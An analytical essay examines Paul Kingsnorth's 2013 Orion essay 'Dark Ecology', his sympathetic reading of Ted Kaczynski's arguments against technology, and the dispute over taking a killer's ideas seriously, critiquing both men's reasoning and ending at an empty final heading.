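# Paul Kingsnorth's essay "Dark Ecology" and his reading of Ted Kaczynski

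## What the essay says and who it is about

"Dark Ecology" is an essay by the English writer Paul Kingsnorth about what an environmentalist can do after losing faith in the environmental movement. It appeared in the January/February 2013 issue of Orion, an American magazine of nature writing. Much of it is about mowing grass with a scythe. Near the start, Kingsnorth says he has been reading the collected works of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and finds them "worryingly convincing". By the end he is asking whether a person can accept Kaczynski's case against modern technology and still reject his bombings.

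Kingsnorth wrote the essay in 2012. The version of *Dark Ecology* on his website places that June's Rio+20 environmental summit in "this year". The essay was online before the year ended, since people in MetaFilter's discussion thread *Dark Ecology* (2013) were already arguing about it two minutes after midnight on 1 January. The Wildlife News (2013) pointed readers to it on 5 January, in the latest issue of the magazine that published it, and The Wilson Quarterly (2013) summarised it that spring. Graywolf Press reprinted it in 2017 in Kingsnorth's collection of 19 essays, *Confessions of a Recovering Environmentalist*. Berry (2017), who reviewed the book for the Sierra Club in *Paul Kingsnorth Ditches False Hope for "Dark Ecology"*, took the phrase "dark ecology" as the name of Kingsnorth's whole philosophy.

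### The two men

Kingsnorth turned forty in October 2012. He had joined road protests in his youth, worked as deputy editor of The Ecologist and spent about twenty years in green campaigning. His book *Real England* (2008) described supermarkets, developers and global markets squeezing out the country's small shops, family farms, orchards and pubs. His environmentalism had begun with a "strong emotional reaction to wild places", he wrote in *Confessions of a Recovering Environmentalist* (2011), an earlier essay that later gave its title to a collection. He thought the movement had lost that feeling. In a New Yorker profile (available on Magzter), he complains that too many environmentalists had no attachment to any actual environment. In 2009 he and Dougald Hine founded the Dark Mountain Project, a network of writers and artists whose manifesto treated the fight against climate change as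 lost and some kind of collapse as certain. When he wrote "Dark Ecology", he was spending his summers teaching people in Scotland and the north of England to use a scythe. He moved to rural Ireland in 2014.

Kaczynski (1942–2023) grew up in Chicago, entered Harvard at sixteen, took a doctorate in mathematics at Michigan and taught at Berkeley for two years before he resigned. In 1971 he settled in a small cabin near Lincoln, Montana. According to Time's *The Unabomber* (2013), his first bomb injured a security guard at Northwestern University on 25 May 1978. His last killed the president of the California Forestry Association in 1995. In between he killed the owner of a computer store and an advertising executive. The Associated Press report in WHYY's *‘Unabomber’ Ted Kaczynski died by suicide in prison medical center* (2023) gives a total of 16 bombings, three deaths and 23 injuries. He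 got The New York Times and The Washington Post to publish his 35,000-word manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", in September 1995 by threatening more violence. His brother David and David's wife, Linda Patrik, recognised him as the author, and agents arrested him the following April. He pleaded guilty in 1998 rather than let his lawyers argue insanity, although a psychiatrist had diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia. The court gave him four life sentences plus thirty years. He died by suicide in a prison medical centre in June 2023.

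Kingsnorth's website text gives the length of the bombing campaign as "twenty years". Orion's *Dark Ecology* has the correct figure, seventeen, though both texts then refer to "those two decades". The magazine also gives the number of injured as 24, while the website gives 23. That change is less clearly a correction, because the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) counts 24 and the Associated Press counts 23. Although Kingsnorth signs the website text "Orion & Dark Mountain, 2014", it looks close to his original manuscript, and the magazine text looks like the edited version.

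### The book and the four premises

The essay opens with the parts of a scythe. Kingsnorth names the handle, which he calls the snath, describes his collection of blades and explains how to hammer a worn edge thin again on a small anvil, a job he has done for years without mastering. He then shifts abruptly to say that he is reading Kaczynski and worries that the book may change his life.

The book Kingsnorth is reading is *Technological Slavery* (Kaczynski, 2010), which collects the manifesto, later essays, prison letters and an interview. Kaczynski begins it by complaining that it is an unorganised collection when it should have been a systematic exposition. The philosopher David Skrbina, who had corresponded with him, wrote the introduction, *A Revolutionary for Our Times* (Skrbina, 2010). In it he calls the bombings deplorable and asks the reader to keep them firmly apart from the discussion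 of technology. Kingsnorth says he is about a third of the way through. The first third contains the manifesto and part of a long essay on hunter-gatherers, and ends well before "Morality and Revolution" and "Hit Where It Hurts". He must have skipped about a little, though, because he quotes a letter printed near the end.

Kingsnorth copies out four premises from the foreword. The first is that "technological progress is carrying us to inevitable disaster", and the second is that "only the collapse of modern technological civilization" can avert it. The third is that the political left is "technological society's first line of defense against revolution". The fourth is that a new revolutionary movement "dedicated to the elimination of technological society" is needed. Kingsnorth says he has heard all this before and is impressed by its clarity. He wonders whether he is suffering from confirmation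 bias, but he can't muster good counterarguments to any of the four, "even the last".

These are Kaczynski's headings, and Kingsnorth leaves out much of what Kaczynski attaches to them. The disaster in the first may be physical, or it may be a loss of dignity that leaves people servile. The collapse in the second would also be a disaster, but Kaczynski accepts it because he expects a later one to be worse. By "the left" he means people drawn indiscriminately to causes, including the environment, so the term would cover many of Kingsnorth's old colleagues. Kingsnorth never returns to this premise. The revolutionary movement in the fourth must be practical and must act "without renouncing a priori the most extreme forms of action". The clause about extreme action makes this premise much harder to agree with than its heading alone.

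Kingsnorth does not want to agree with Kaczynski, for two reasons. The first is that if he did, he would have to change his life "properly, deeply". He has already given up television, credit cards and smartphones and grows some of his own food, but he still feels embedded in what Kaczynski calls the techno-industrial system. This means modern technology and the economy and institutions that depend on it. He points out that he is typing the essay on a laptop with a broadband connection.

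The other reason is the violence, and here Kingsnorth quotes Kaczynski at some length. Kaczynski recalls a crisis at the age of 24, when he was so miserable that he stopped caring whether he lived or died, and so felt free to do anything he liked. He went to live in the woods. In August 1983 he hiked to his favourite plateau, found a road running through it, and decided to work on "getting back at the system. Revenge." Kingsnorth writes that he can identify with nearly every word of this, "including, sometimes, the last one".

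Kaczynski had been building bombs for more than five years by August 1983, which contradicts the impression a reader would get from the essay alone, that he turned to violence because people ruined his woods. Sally Johnson's court-ordered psychiatric report, *Forensic Evaluation* (1998), describes writings in which he planned to murder a scientist in 1971, the year he built the cabin. It also quotes his account, from notes he completed in 1979, of what looks like the same crisis at 24. He wrote that what was new was that "I really felt I could kill someone", and he resolved to kill and to avoid detection so that he could kill again. The passage Kingsnorth quotes, from a letter Kaczynski wrote in prison decades later, includes none of this. The crisis may have had little to do with technology. Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber Psychiatric Report Released* traces the turning point to 1966, when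 Kaczynski went to see a psychiatrist about wanting to become a woman, left without raising it and came away full of hatred. The four premises have to be judged on other grounds, but Kingsnorth sympathises with a man driven to revenge by the loss of a wild place, and Kaczynski partly created that picture of himself later.

### Illich, Schumacher and the convivial tool

Kingsnorth then returns to the scythe and discusses gentler critics of technology. Ivan Illich, a social philosopher of the 1970s, wrote of convivial tools, which their users can understand and control without depending on large organisations. Illich argued that advanced technologies take that control away and leave people in "modernized poverty", more like parts of a machine than owners of a tool. The economist E. F. Schumacher argued for technology on a human scale. When called a crank, he replied that a crank is small, strong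 and energy efficient, "and it makes revolutions", a reply Kingsnorth enjoys repeating.

These writers were fashionable for a while, but Kingsnorth says Thatcher, Reagan and three decades of cheap oil buried their ideas. He treats Kaczynski as a violent latecomer to the same line of thought, who hoped in vain that his bombs would start a revolution "from the ashes of their thinking". He concedes to the critics who had called *Real England* nostalgic that the age of human autonomy, if there ever was one, is probably behind us. He then turns to the scything courses and comically denounces the brushcutter, the petrol-driven machine that has replaced the scythe on road verges and even in nature reserves. He thinks people prefer it out of something like religious faith in complexity.

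### The quarrel with Peter Kareiva

Kingsnorth argues that by 2012 the green movement was in a midlife crisis. Every problem that governments had identified at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio had got worse, and the greens, though broadly right, were losing. In response, a group of greens he calls "neo-environmentalists" had emerged, who favoured new technology, markets and managing nature for human benefit. He lists Stewart Brand, Mark Lynas, Emma Marris and several others, and compares them to the free-market economists of the early 1970s, who were also a confident, mostly American and mostly male group gathered round a few think tanks while an old orthodoxy was failing.

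Kingsnorth's main target is Peter Kareiva, then chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, one of the world's largest environmental organisations. Kareiva held that nature is tough and recovers from most of the damage people do to it, that there is no wilderness free of human influence, and that trying to keep development out of large ecosystems is mostly futile. He asked whether halting deforestation in the Amazon was feasible, or "even necessary".

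Kingsnorth grants the neo-environmentalists a surprising amount. They are "at least half right", he says:

- small-scale, convivial methods will not work in an economy organised as this one is, and cannot support nine billion people who all want to live like the middle class;
- the human impact on the planet is enormous and irreversible;
- conservationists have sometimes idealised nature before industry, and green campaigns often exaggerate;
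- the movement has hit a wall.

He objects to the conclusions they draw from this. He says that he has never met a conservationist who believed in "pristine, pre-human" nature, and that the neo-environmentalists are therefore refuting a view nobody holds. In his view, the Amazon, where people have lived for millennia, is worth protecting because it is wild in the sense of self-willed. Humans live in it and off it, but no species controls it. He then quotes an article by Kareiva, Michelle Marvier and Robert Lalasz, who wanted conservation to enhance the natural systems "that benefit the widest number of people" and to measure its success "in large part by its relevance to people". Kingsnorth takes this to mean that the wild is dead and "we can effectively do what we like, and we should".

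That goes well beyond the quoted lines. A conservationist could judge success largely by benefit to people and still protect many forests, for the people who live in them or for the rain they bring. Kingsnorth has just accused his opponents of building a straw man, and here he comes close to building one himself. His narrower complaint, that the article gives up protecting "biodiversity for biodiversity's sake", is better supported, because the three authors say so outright. That disagreement is about value, and measuring nature's resilience will not settle it.

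Kingsnorth then returns to Kaczynski, who claimed that wilderness could be saved permanently "only by eliminating the technoindustrial system". Kareiva, a leading conservationist, now tells the movement to stop trying to keep wild places wild, which looks to Kingsnorth like an admission that industrial society and wilderness cannot both last. He writes that the neo-environmentalists may leave the "deliciously ironic legacy" of "proving the Unabomber right". But Kareiva's retreat shows only that one influential scientist thought the old goal was mistaken, not that it was impossible.

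### The progress trap and the five answers

Kingsnorth next borrows the term "progress trap" from the Canadian writer Ronald Wright. It means an improvement that proves harmful once it is too late to go back. Kingsnorth follows the idea from Stone Age hunting through early farming to genetically modified crops, and concludes that progress is a "ratchet" in which each turn creates problems that call for another.

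The two versions differ partway through this argument. On his website, Kingsnorth defends Edward Abbey, the American desert writer, whom Kareiva had mocked for romanticising his time alone in the wild. He quotes Abbey's forecast of a society "nuclear-powered, computer-directed, firmly and thoroughly policed", in which the domination of nature leads to the domination of people. The Orion version omits this passage and goes straight from the crops to the charge of romanticising the past. The omission matters a little because Abbey's fear for personal liberty is closer to Kaczynski's main concern than most of the surrounding text.

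Kingsnorth expects the neo-environmentalists to win in the short term, because they tell this civilisation what it wants to hear, but to fail in the end. He thinks an economic and social collapse has already begun and may take decades. This leads him to ask whether it is possible to be convinced by Kaczynski while rejecting what he did. His answer is hardly an argument: "It's going to have to be, because it's where I am right now."

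He then lists things he considers a waste of time. These include hoping that new ideas or new technology will get us out of the trap, the usual campaigning, trying to reform or tame "the machine", drawing up a rational plan for a better world, and trying to live in the past. The last entry on the list combines romanticising hunter-gatherers with sending "bombs to computer store owners". The first person Kaczynski killed, Hugh Scrutton, owned a computer store.

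Kingsnorth gives five "tentative answers" to the question of what would not be a waste of time. The first is to withdraw from the political fight in order to rethink, and to refuse to help the machine advance, which he calls "a deeply moral position". The second is to preserve nonhuman life, by buying land and letting it go wild, working for a conservation group or standing in front of a bulldozer. The third is to do physical work in a particular place, with a scythe or its equivalent. The fourth is to insist that nature has a value beyond its use to people, a view he is happy to call ecocentrism. The fifth is to build refuges for creatures, skills and things worth keeping, like a monastery librarian in the Dark Ages.

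Kingsnorth's answers include blocking bulldozers and founding conservation groups, which look very like the campaigning he has just written off and make his withdrawal more active than the word suggests. Perhaps the difference is that they aim to protect a single wood or meadow instead of the climate. He calls this "a personal philosophy for a dark time: a dark ecology", and admits that he has been talking to himself and that none of it will save the world.

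The philosopher Timothy Morton uses the term "dark ecology" for a different idea, that ecological thinking should give up "Nature" as something pure and separate and accept how strangely entangled people are with other beings. Morton mentioned the coincidence in a comment under the essay in Orion.

At the end of the essay, Kingsnorth goes out to mow with a new scythe, managing the land "not like a god but like a tenant". As he mows, he concedes that the earth is "more resilient than fragile", as Kareiva had claimed. He also admits that the scythe, his favourite tool, is a progress trap too, though one slow and limited enough for its user to understand and take responsibility for.

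## Why Kaczynski and Kingsnorth think technology cannot be steered

Kingsnorth presents Kaczynski's conclusions but hardly any of the reasoning behind them. The arguments that convinced him are in Kaczynski's manifesto, mainly in paragraphs 94 to 140.

One of Kaczynski's central claims is technological autonomy, the idea that technology develops under its own pressures and no person or government really steers it. In the foreword to the 2010 edition, he grants that people can decide what to do with a particular machine at a particular time, so cancelling one power station would not refute him. But he says they cannot control the overall development of technology or its long-term consequences for society.

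### Kaczynski's argument

Kaczynski defines freedom as having control, either alone or in a small group, over the "life-and-death issues" of one's own existence, such as food, shelter and defence, without supervision by any large organisation (paragraph 94). This definition excludes a well-paid citizen of a democracy who shops at a supermarket, but may include a hungry hunter. A reader who rejects it can accept much of what follows without being very alarmed.

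Kaczynski argues that industrial production needs the cooperation of enormous numbers of people, so somebody has to make decisions for all of them. If a decision affects a million people, each has on average a one-millionth share in making it (paragraph 117). He thinks any industrial society has to organise itself in much the same way, whatever its rulers believe, so he does not blame capitalism or socialism for how little say each person has (paragraph 119).

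Kaczynski argues that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and drop the rest, and he chooses medicine, the hardest case for him, as his example (paragraph 121). Medical progress depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on expensive equipment that only a rich industrial economy can supply, so a society that wants modern medicine has to keep its industry. He adds that medicine creates problems of its own (paragraph 122). If doctors cure diabetes, he says, people with a genetic tendency to it will have more children, the genes will spread, and governments will end up managing human heredity. This second argument is much weaker because it depends on a long chain of guesses about genes and governments.

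Kaczynski also thinks that people accept technology one piece at a time, and that each piece looks desirable (paragraph 128). He says it would have been absurd to resist the telephone. But together these sensible choices produce a world in which politicians, executives and distant technicians decide the average person's fate. In a note he compares this to a grandmaster suggesting moves to a chess player. Each good suggestion is a favour, but if the grandmaster suggests every move, there is no point in playing.

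Kaczynski uses the car to show how a choice turns into an obligation (paragraph 127). People on foot could once go anywhere at any pace, without traffic rules or dependence on other people's equipment. The first cars took no freedom from walkers, and nobody had to buy one. As cars became common, governments had to regulate them, and drivers faced licensing, tests, insurance and monthly payments. Cities spread out until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops, so they had to drive or take public transport, which gave them even less control over their movements than driving. People who still walk also have to wait at traffic lights that mainly serve drivers.

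This is probably the best passage in the manifesto, because its argument doesn't depend on anyone being stupid or wicked. It is less clear that nobody was steering. Planners and voters had a say in where the roads and shops went, and the Dutch, who own plenty of cars, have kept cities where people can manage with a bicycle. That is some control, though not enough for Kaczynski, who counts a traffic light as a loss of freedom.

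Kaczynski argues that once people adopt a technology, they and the whole economy come to depend on it. He asks the reader to imagine removing computers (paragraph 129), and concludes that a society can never again do without an innovation "unless it is replaced by some still more advanced innovation".

Kaczynski infers from this that reform must fail. People who want to protect freedom have to resist surveillance, propaganda, genetic engineering and much else at the same time (paragraph 130). If they win, most of them relax, while the scientists keep working (paragraph 132). Laws and customs eventually break down, but the technology remains available (paragraph 133). A reform large enough to make a lasting difference would be so disruptive that people would not attempt it, or would soon reverse it (paragraph 111). He compares technology to a strong neighbour who demands a piece of a weaker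 man's land, settles for half of what he asked, and comes back later for more (paragraph 125).

Kaczynski thinks people can wreck the technological system even though they cannot guide it, and he says that technology is not inevitable (paragraph 180). He supports this by distinguishing small-scale technology, which a small community can use without outside help, from technology that depends on large organisations (paragraph 208). When the Roman Empire fell apart, a village craftsman could still build a water wheel, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair and nobody rebuilt them. A refrigerator is like the aqueducts because it needs factory parts and a supply of electricity (paragraph 209).

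Much of this comes from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who wrote about technique, the drive to find the most efficient method in every field of life. Machines and advertising campaigns are both examples. Kaczynski's idea of the system is just as broad, which is why he spends so long on schooling, propaganda and psychology. In a postscript, he says he wrote the manifesto for people who would never work their way through Ellul's *The Technological Society*, and he makes no claim to originality.

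Sean Fleming, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, checked this against Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters in two American university archives, including copies of much of what the FBI took from the cabin. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), Fleming found that Kaczynski took his critique of technology mainly from Ellul. Kaczynski adapted his belief that people need to struggle for real goals from the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. He rejected Ellul's remedy, because he thought the spiritual transformation of society that Ellul hoped for was a dream.

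### Kingsnorth's progress trap

Kingsnorth reaches a similar conclusion through history. In his Orion essay, he takes the idea of the progress trap from Ronald Wright, whose earliest example is hunting. People became extremely good at hunting around 15,000 years ago. Wright mentions one site where hunters killed 1,000 mammoths and another where they killed more than 100,000 horses. Easy meat let the population grow, which added more hunters, and eventually they ran short of game.

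Kingsnorth next relies on *Pandora's Seed*, by the geneticist Spencer Wells. Wells argues that people had to take up farming because they had killed off most of their prey and had too many people to feed, not because it was a better life. Their health, he says, collapsed as a result.

Kingsnorth then turns to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops, pesticides and herbicides between the 1940s and the 1970s. Its defenders say it fed a billion people who would otherwise have starved. "And maybe it did," Kingsnorth replies, "but then we had to keep feeding them", and their children. The chemicals also killed wildlife, and fields of a single crop damaged the soil and reduced the variety that had once limited disease. Now, he says, people offer genetically modified crops as the moral and necessary solution. He bets that in forty years their successors will make the same case for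 something else, perhaps vat-grown meat.

Kingsnorth therefore describes progress as a ratchet. Every turn, he writes, forces people "more tightly into the gears of a machine" that they had to build to solve the problems of earlier progress. Kaczynski had used nearly the same example in 1995, when he predicted that genetically engineered food plants would let the population keep growing and that crowding would then cause stress and aggression (paragraph 170).

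Kingsnorth's version has two weaknesses. First, it relies heavily on the idea that more food produces more people, which may have been true of mammoth hunters but has fit recent history poorly. Women worldwide now have roughly half as many children as they did in the 1960s, although farmers grow far more food. Second, Kingsnorth treats having to keep feeding people as a drawback of growing more food, which is a strange objection. He partly recognizes this when he adds that "them" should perhaps be "us".

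The other weakness in Kingsnorth's argument is that he never explains why the answer to a failing technology has to be another technology. A government worried about pesticides could pay farmers to use less of them, or to bring back older varieties. Kaczynski's point about dependence partly fills this gap, because once billions of people live on high yields, no government can go back to low ones. Kingsnorth's history extends the argument over a longer period than the manifesto does, but most of the reasoning comes from Kaczynski.

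### The scythe and the brushcutter

Kingsnorth also offers his own scythe as evidence. He concedes that a tractor will cut a five-acre meadow much faster than a team of people with scythes, but says that on small plots a brushcutter is heavier, more dangerous and no faster than a scythe, and hacks at the grass instead of slicing it. He concludes that performance cannot explain why people still choose the brushcutter, and that they do so because they believe in "the religion of complexity", in which new and noisy things must be better than old and quiet ones.

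This is closer to Ellul than to Kaczynski. In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, the American writer David Watson, using the pen name Fulano, quotes Ellul's remark that modern man transfers his sense of the sacred "to technique itself". But Kingsnorth provides most of the evidence for a more practical explanation, which is that a brushcutter takes less skill to use than a scythe. A scythe has to be sharpened every five minutes or so, and now and then its edge needs hammering thin, which even Kingsnorth finds difficult. People travel to his courses to learn the basics. A council with miles of verge and a changing workforce can hand someone a brushcutter after much less training, so it may be the better tool for the council even if an expert would do better with a scythe.

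That explanation weakens the talk of religion, but Kingsnorth's larger complaint still applies to the brushcutter. A machine that lets an employer do without skilled mowers is a fair example of what Ivan Illich objected to.

Kingsnorth closes by admitting that the scythe is a progress trap too, which is honest but rather damaging to his argument. He says that the scythe, like the microchip, has helped people control their surroundings and speed up that control. If even a scythe is a trap, the term covers almost every useful tool, and the real distinction is between tools that one person can govern and tools that nobody can. Kaczynski instead asks whether a small community could manage without outside help. A smith could make a scythe blade, but Kingsnorth's own scythe has a rubberised protector and hex sockets, so it might not quite meet that test.

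### Where the two men part

Kaczynski and Kingsnorth both predict disaster, but they fear different kinds. Kaczynski writes mostly about servility, while Kingsnorth has in mind extinctions, vanishing forests and economic breakdown.

Kaczynski and Kingsnorth both expect that only collapse will end the process. Kingsnorth writes that nothing can break the cycle "bar some kind of reset", a fall to a simpler level of civilisation. He forecasts this collapse without recommending it, whereas Kaczynski wants to bring it about.

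Kingsnorth drops the premise about the left. He blames corporations and an obsession with carbon for how environmentalism went wrong. Kaczynski blames activists with too many causes, who in his view took over the radical group Earth First! and turned it into another left-wing faction.

Early in the essay, Kingsnorth says he cannot find good arguments against revolution, but by the end he has abandoned the idea. He writes that it is "far too late" to dismantle the machine rationally and asks who would want to, acknowledging that its benefits keep people quiet. He is more fatalistic than Kaczynski, who thought a small, determined movement could succeed once the system was in serious trouble.

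These differences stem from what each man wants to save. Kaczynski opens *Industrial Society and Its Future* with a list of industry's harms, and puts damage to the natural world last, after unfulfilling lives, indignity and psychological suffering. Kingsnorth cares about freedom too, and says people should value autonomy most, but he writes about the Amazon when he explains why Kaczynski might be right.

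Fleming shows that Kaczynski's love of nature was sincere, which supports a green reading of him, though some critics have thought it a pose. The writer Alston Chase pointed out that a 1972 essay by Kaczynski contains many of the manifesto's ideas but never mentions nature. But Kaczynski had already complained to The Wilderness Society in February 1969 that managing wild areas for visitors would leave them not really wild, and in 1979 he defined wildness as whatever organised society does not control.

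But Kaczynski mostly meant a place where a person could be free. In a 2004 letter he said he preferred abandoned wasteland, even land ravaged by loggers or miners, to a national park, because on wasteland one could hunt, build a shelter and "get off the leash". He wrote to Friends of the Earth in the 1970s hoping to find people who shared his hatred of technology, not because he thought such groups did any good. Later he drafted advice urging Earth First! members to "get out of the woods" and attack the structures that keep the system running. Fleming calls his ideology a second or third cousin of environmentalism, which seems about right.

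In paragraph 139 of the manifesto, Kaczynski allows that a rational plan may some day settle environmental problems, because solving them would serve the system. He would still have wanted to destroy the system. Kingsnorth expects the neo-environmentalists to fail, and treats their retreat from wilderness as a sign that Kaczynski was right. Kaczynski could have felt just as vindicated if they succeeded, because he dreaded a planet managed by experts. The two men agree that Peter Kareiva's kind of conservation would end the wild, but disagree about whether it would work.

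### Were hunter-gatherers better off?

Kingsnorth takes some bold claims from Wells. He says that people of the late Palaeolithic, between 30,000 and 9000 BCE, were taller on average than any people since, including late twentieth-century Americans. He also says that their pelvic bones suggest better health than at any later time, and that they typically lived longer than people did "for the next six thousand years", which implies that people after that lived longer still.

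Later research supports part of this. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the skeletons and DNA of 167 ancient Europeans and found that early farmers were nearly four centimetres shorter than expected from their genes, relative to the hunter-gatherers before them. Poor diet or disease in childhood would explain that. But in a 2023 study covering Europe, the Levant, the Nile Valley, South Asia and China, Jay Stock and colleagues found that the pattern varied by region. In some regions people had begun to shrink before farming started. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated crops themselves over a long period, height stayed fairly stable. In central and northern Europe people later grew taller, at about the time they adapted to drinking milk. Farming probably did harm many early farmers, but there was no single worldwide collapse. The claim about height is also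 weaker than it sounds, since Americans were not the tallest people in the world even in the late twentieth century.

Kingsnorth might have been more cautious if he had read a little further in the book on his desk. He had got about as far as the opening pages of "The Truth About Primitive Life", in which Kaczynski attacks romantic accounts of hunter-gatherers. Kaczynski mocks anarcho-primitivists, radicals who want to abolish civilisation, for believing that people before civilisation plucked food from the trees and spent the rest of their time playing. He traces their belief in short working hours partly to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who had put the working week of the Dobe Bushmen in southern Africa at about 15 hours. Kaczynski says this covered only hunting and foraging. With food preparation, firewood and other chores, the total was more than 40 hours, according to Elizabeth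 Cashdan's summary of the original research. He admits that he had not seen the original study, but adds from experience that preparing wild food is "very often a pain in the neck". He also estimates that the Siriono of Bolivia worked far more than 60 hours a week.

None of this weakens Kaczynski's own case much. He valued primitive life because it gave people control over their survival, and people can have that control and still be exhausted. The same points weaken Kingsnorth's case a little more, because he says that farming was probably "physically harder" than the life it replaced. But he also says, correctly, that one can believe in the ratchet without thinking the Palaeolithic was a paradise. A ratchet requires only a step that people could not reverse, and growing populations would have made farming such a step whether or not it made people shorter.

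### Technologies that people have restrained

In 1995, Kaczynski listed the thinning of the ozone layer among the dangers whose outcome no one knew (paragraph 169). Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the refrigerants and aerosol gases that destroy ozone. Every country joined, and the restraint has lasted for decades. Production of these gases has almost stopped, and the ozone layer is recovering.

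Kaczynski could reply that the case falls under his exception for replacement, since people kept their refrigerators and manufacturers switched to other chemicals. A working ozone layer also suits the system as well as everyone else. Kingsnorth could point out that the main substitutes proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, so that in 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to cut those too. Solving one problem did create another, as the ratchet predicts, but the second problem was smaller and governments acted on it, so if this is a trap, people are getting out of it.

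Opponents of data centres in many American towns have lately come closer to plain refusal. They complain about electricity bills and water use and try to stop companies from building nearby. The objection that such retreats are local is stronger here, because a company that loses in one town can build in another, and a local ban restricts buildings rather than computing itself. Kaczynski would add that campaigners stop once they win and that countries fear falling behind their rivals (paragraphs 132 and 195). It is too early to know whether such bans will last.

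These replies are a problem because they can explain away almost any counterexample. Kaczynski's first principle of history is that a small change to a long-term trend soon fades, and that any such change that lasts was in the direction the trend was already moving (paragraph 100). He calls this "almost a tautology" and uses it to dismiss the American Revolution as a counterexample, arguing that it only sped up a development already under way in Britain's colonies (paragraph 109). By this reasoning, no lasting reform can count against him. He does describe his principles as rules of thumb that have exceptions (paragraph 110), but the conclusion he goes on to draw allows none.

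Kaczynski treated his own failed predictions in much the same way. In 1995 he thought that compulsory treatment to stop children from becoming criminals might soon be available. In a note added in 2016 he admitted that it had not begun, and concluded that threats to freedom tend to come from unexpected directions. His example was people's dependence on electronic media, which he said no one had foreseen in 1970. This is reasonable, but it suggests that he was much better at describing how people had lost control of past technologies than at predicting which ones they would fail to control next.

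## The dispute over taking a killer's argument seriously

"Dark Ecology" started a long argument among its readers. Orion's web page collected 315 comments before the magazine closed the discussion, and the MetaFilter thread drew 149. The press argued about the essay much less, and there is no sign of an outcry there in 2013 over the Kaczynski passages. The Wilson Quarterly told its readers that Kingsnorth did not condone violent revolution, and the website Third Coast Activist praised him for facing the ecological crisis honestly.

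Even in Orion's comments, readers wrote far more about overpopulation, the Gaia theory and how to start a discussion group than about Kaczynski. One reader, though, defended the bombings at great length, citing military law, and much of the argument about violence consists of replies to that reader.

Kingsnorth commented at least twice. In the first comment he thanked people and asked them to get his name right, since it had by then turned into "Killingworth". He wrote the second after the defender of the bombings suggested considering Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, as a political martyr. Kingsnorth called this "impressive trolling" and said that Kaczynski's morals, trial and strategies were "a diversion from the thrust of my piece". He had good reason to be annoyed, but Kaczynski's morals were part of the piece, because it asks whether a person can be convinced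 by Kaczynski and still reject what he did.

Kingsnorth became much better known in April 2014, when The New York Times Magazine published a long profile of him, *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (Smith, 2014). Hot Air's *The environmentalist who gave up* (2014) quoted the profile's account of critics who had called him and his friends "doomers", "nihilists" and, in Kingsnorth's favourite version, "crazy collapsitarians". Power Line's *Green Weenie of the Week* (2014) made fun of yurts and composting toilets. Grist's *Climate change got you down this Earth Day* began with its writer's excitement that a magazine had profiled an environmentalist at all. By then people were mostly arguing about whether he had given up.

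Kingsnorth's critics in 2017 seem to have been more troubled by his views on nation and nature than by his reading of Kaczynski. In March of that year, The Guardian published his essay "The Lie of the Land", in which he publicly admitted that he supported Brexit, as Ivakhiv (2017) noted in *What's over that dark mountain?* The Out of the Woods collective attacked him in an essay now available from The Anarchist Library as *Lies Of The Land*. Its introduction presents the dispute as one about nationalism and how it differs from indigenous struggles.

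In her exchange with Kingsnorth in the Los Angeles Review of Books, *Letter to the Editor*, Jennifer Peterson cited "Dark Ecology", but for its advice to preserve nonhuman life and to value nature beyond its usefulness. She took this as evidence that he imagines nature as "not human". Kingsnorth objected that his book says people are part of nature. Peterson agreed that it does, but replied that his ideas about nature were still cultural and that he would not admit this.

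### Does quoting Kaczynski dignify him?

Some readers thought Kingsnorth should not have quoted Kaczynski with respect. One of Orion's commenters asked sarcastically whether Ted Bundy and Charles Manson were unsung prophets too. Another questioned the passage where Kingsnorth contrasts Kaczynski with critics of technology who write books and give lectures. Kaczynski "wasn't just theorizing about being a revolutionary", Kingsnorth writes. "He meant it." The reader asked whether this implied that the others don't mean it unless they maim and murder.

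This is a fair complaint about a careless sentence. Just before it, Kingsnorth describes people losing eyes, fingers and lives, so he isn't hiding what Kaczynski did. But he treats the killing as proof of Kaczynski's sincerity, and the essay quotes Kaczynski at length twice about his feelings while naming none of his victims.

Skrbina (2015), the philosopher who wrote the introduction to the book on Kingsnorth's desk, argues for judging Kaczynski's ideas apart from the man. He wrote *On the Question of Technological Slavery* in response to an article about Kaczynski in The American Reader, which had asked him for a reply but never printed it. He says that Kaczynski, imprisoned for life, threatens nobody, but that his ideas may still be right. He also says that people who cannot refute those ideas talk about Kaczynski's sexual insecurities and diagnosis instead. So far his reasoning is sound,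 since an argument is no worse because a murderer made it.

However, Skrbina does not keep the two apart for long. He compares the bombings with an American helicopter attack that killed five people in Afghanistan in October 2013, and asks why Kaczynski's three killings still cause outrage when those five deaths caused hardly any. He says that the Afghan deaths were indefensible because nothing could be gained by them, while Kaczynski's actions were deplorable but got the manifesto published and forced people to notice the problem of technology. He concludes that "we are appalled by Kaczynski—because he won".

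The comparison might show that people should be angrier about the helicopter, but it does not excuse the bombs. When Skrbina contrasts pointless killings with killings that achieved something, he gives the bombings some credit for their results. This is what worries readers who dislike seeing Kaczynski quoted respectfully.

The Norwegian philosopher Ole Martin Moen takes that fear more seriously. In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), he admits that discussing ideas spread by violence may help make violence an effective way to spread them. He discusses Kaczynski's ideas anyway because they are already famous, and he thinks the worst outcome is for everybody to know them and nobody to criticise them carefully. He also hopes that showing exactly where a terrorist's reasoning goes wrong may deter possible followers better than condemnation does. He offers no evidence for this, and it may not deter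 somebody who has already decided to kill, but it seems reasonable for readers who are still making up their minds.

Moen's defence applies only partly to Kingsnorth. It justifies reading Kaczynski and arguing with him, whereas Kingsnorth says he can't find good counterarguments and then returns to the subject of his scythe. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Moen quotes, is a closer comparison. In a well-known 2000 article, Joy admitted that he saw some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning, but only after calling his actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. Kingsnorth never condemns Kaczynski that plainly. He was entitled to take the argument seriously, but having done so in public, he owed his readers a better account of what was wrong with it, or at least of why the bombings were wrong.

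### Do the premises lead to violence?

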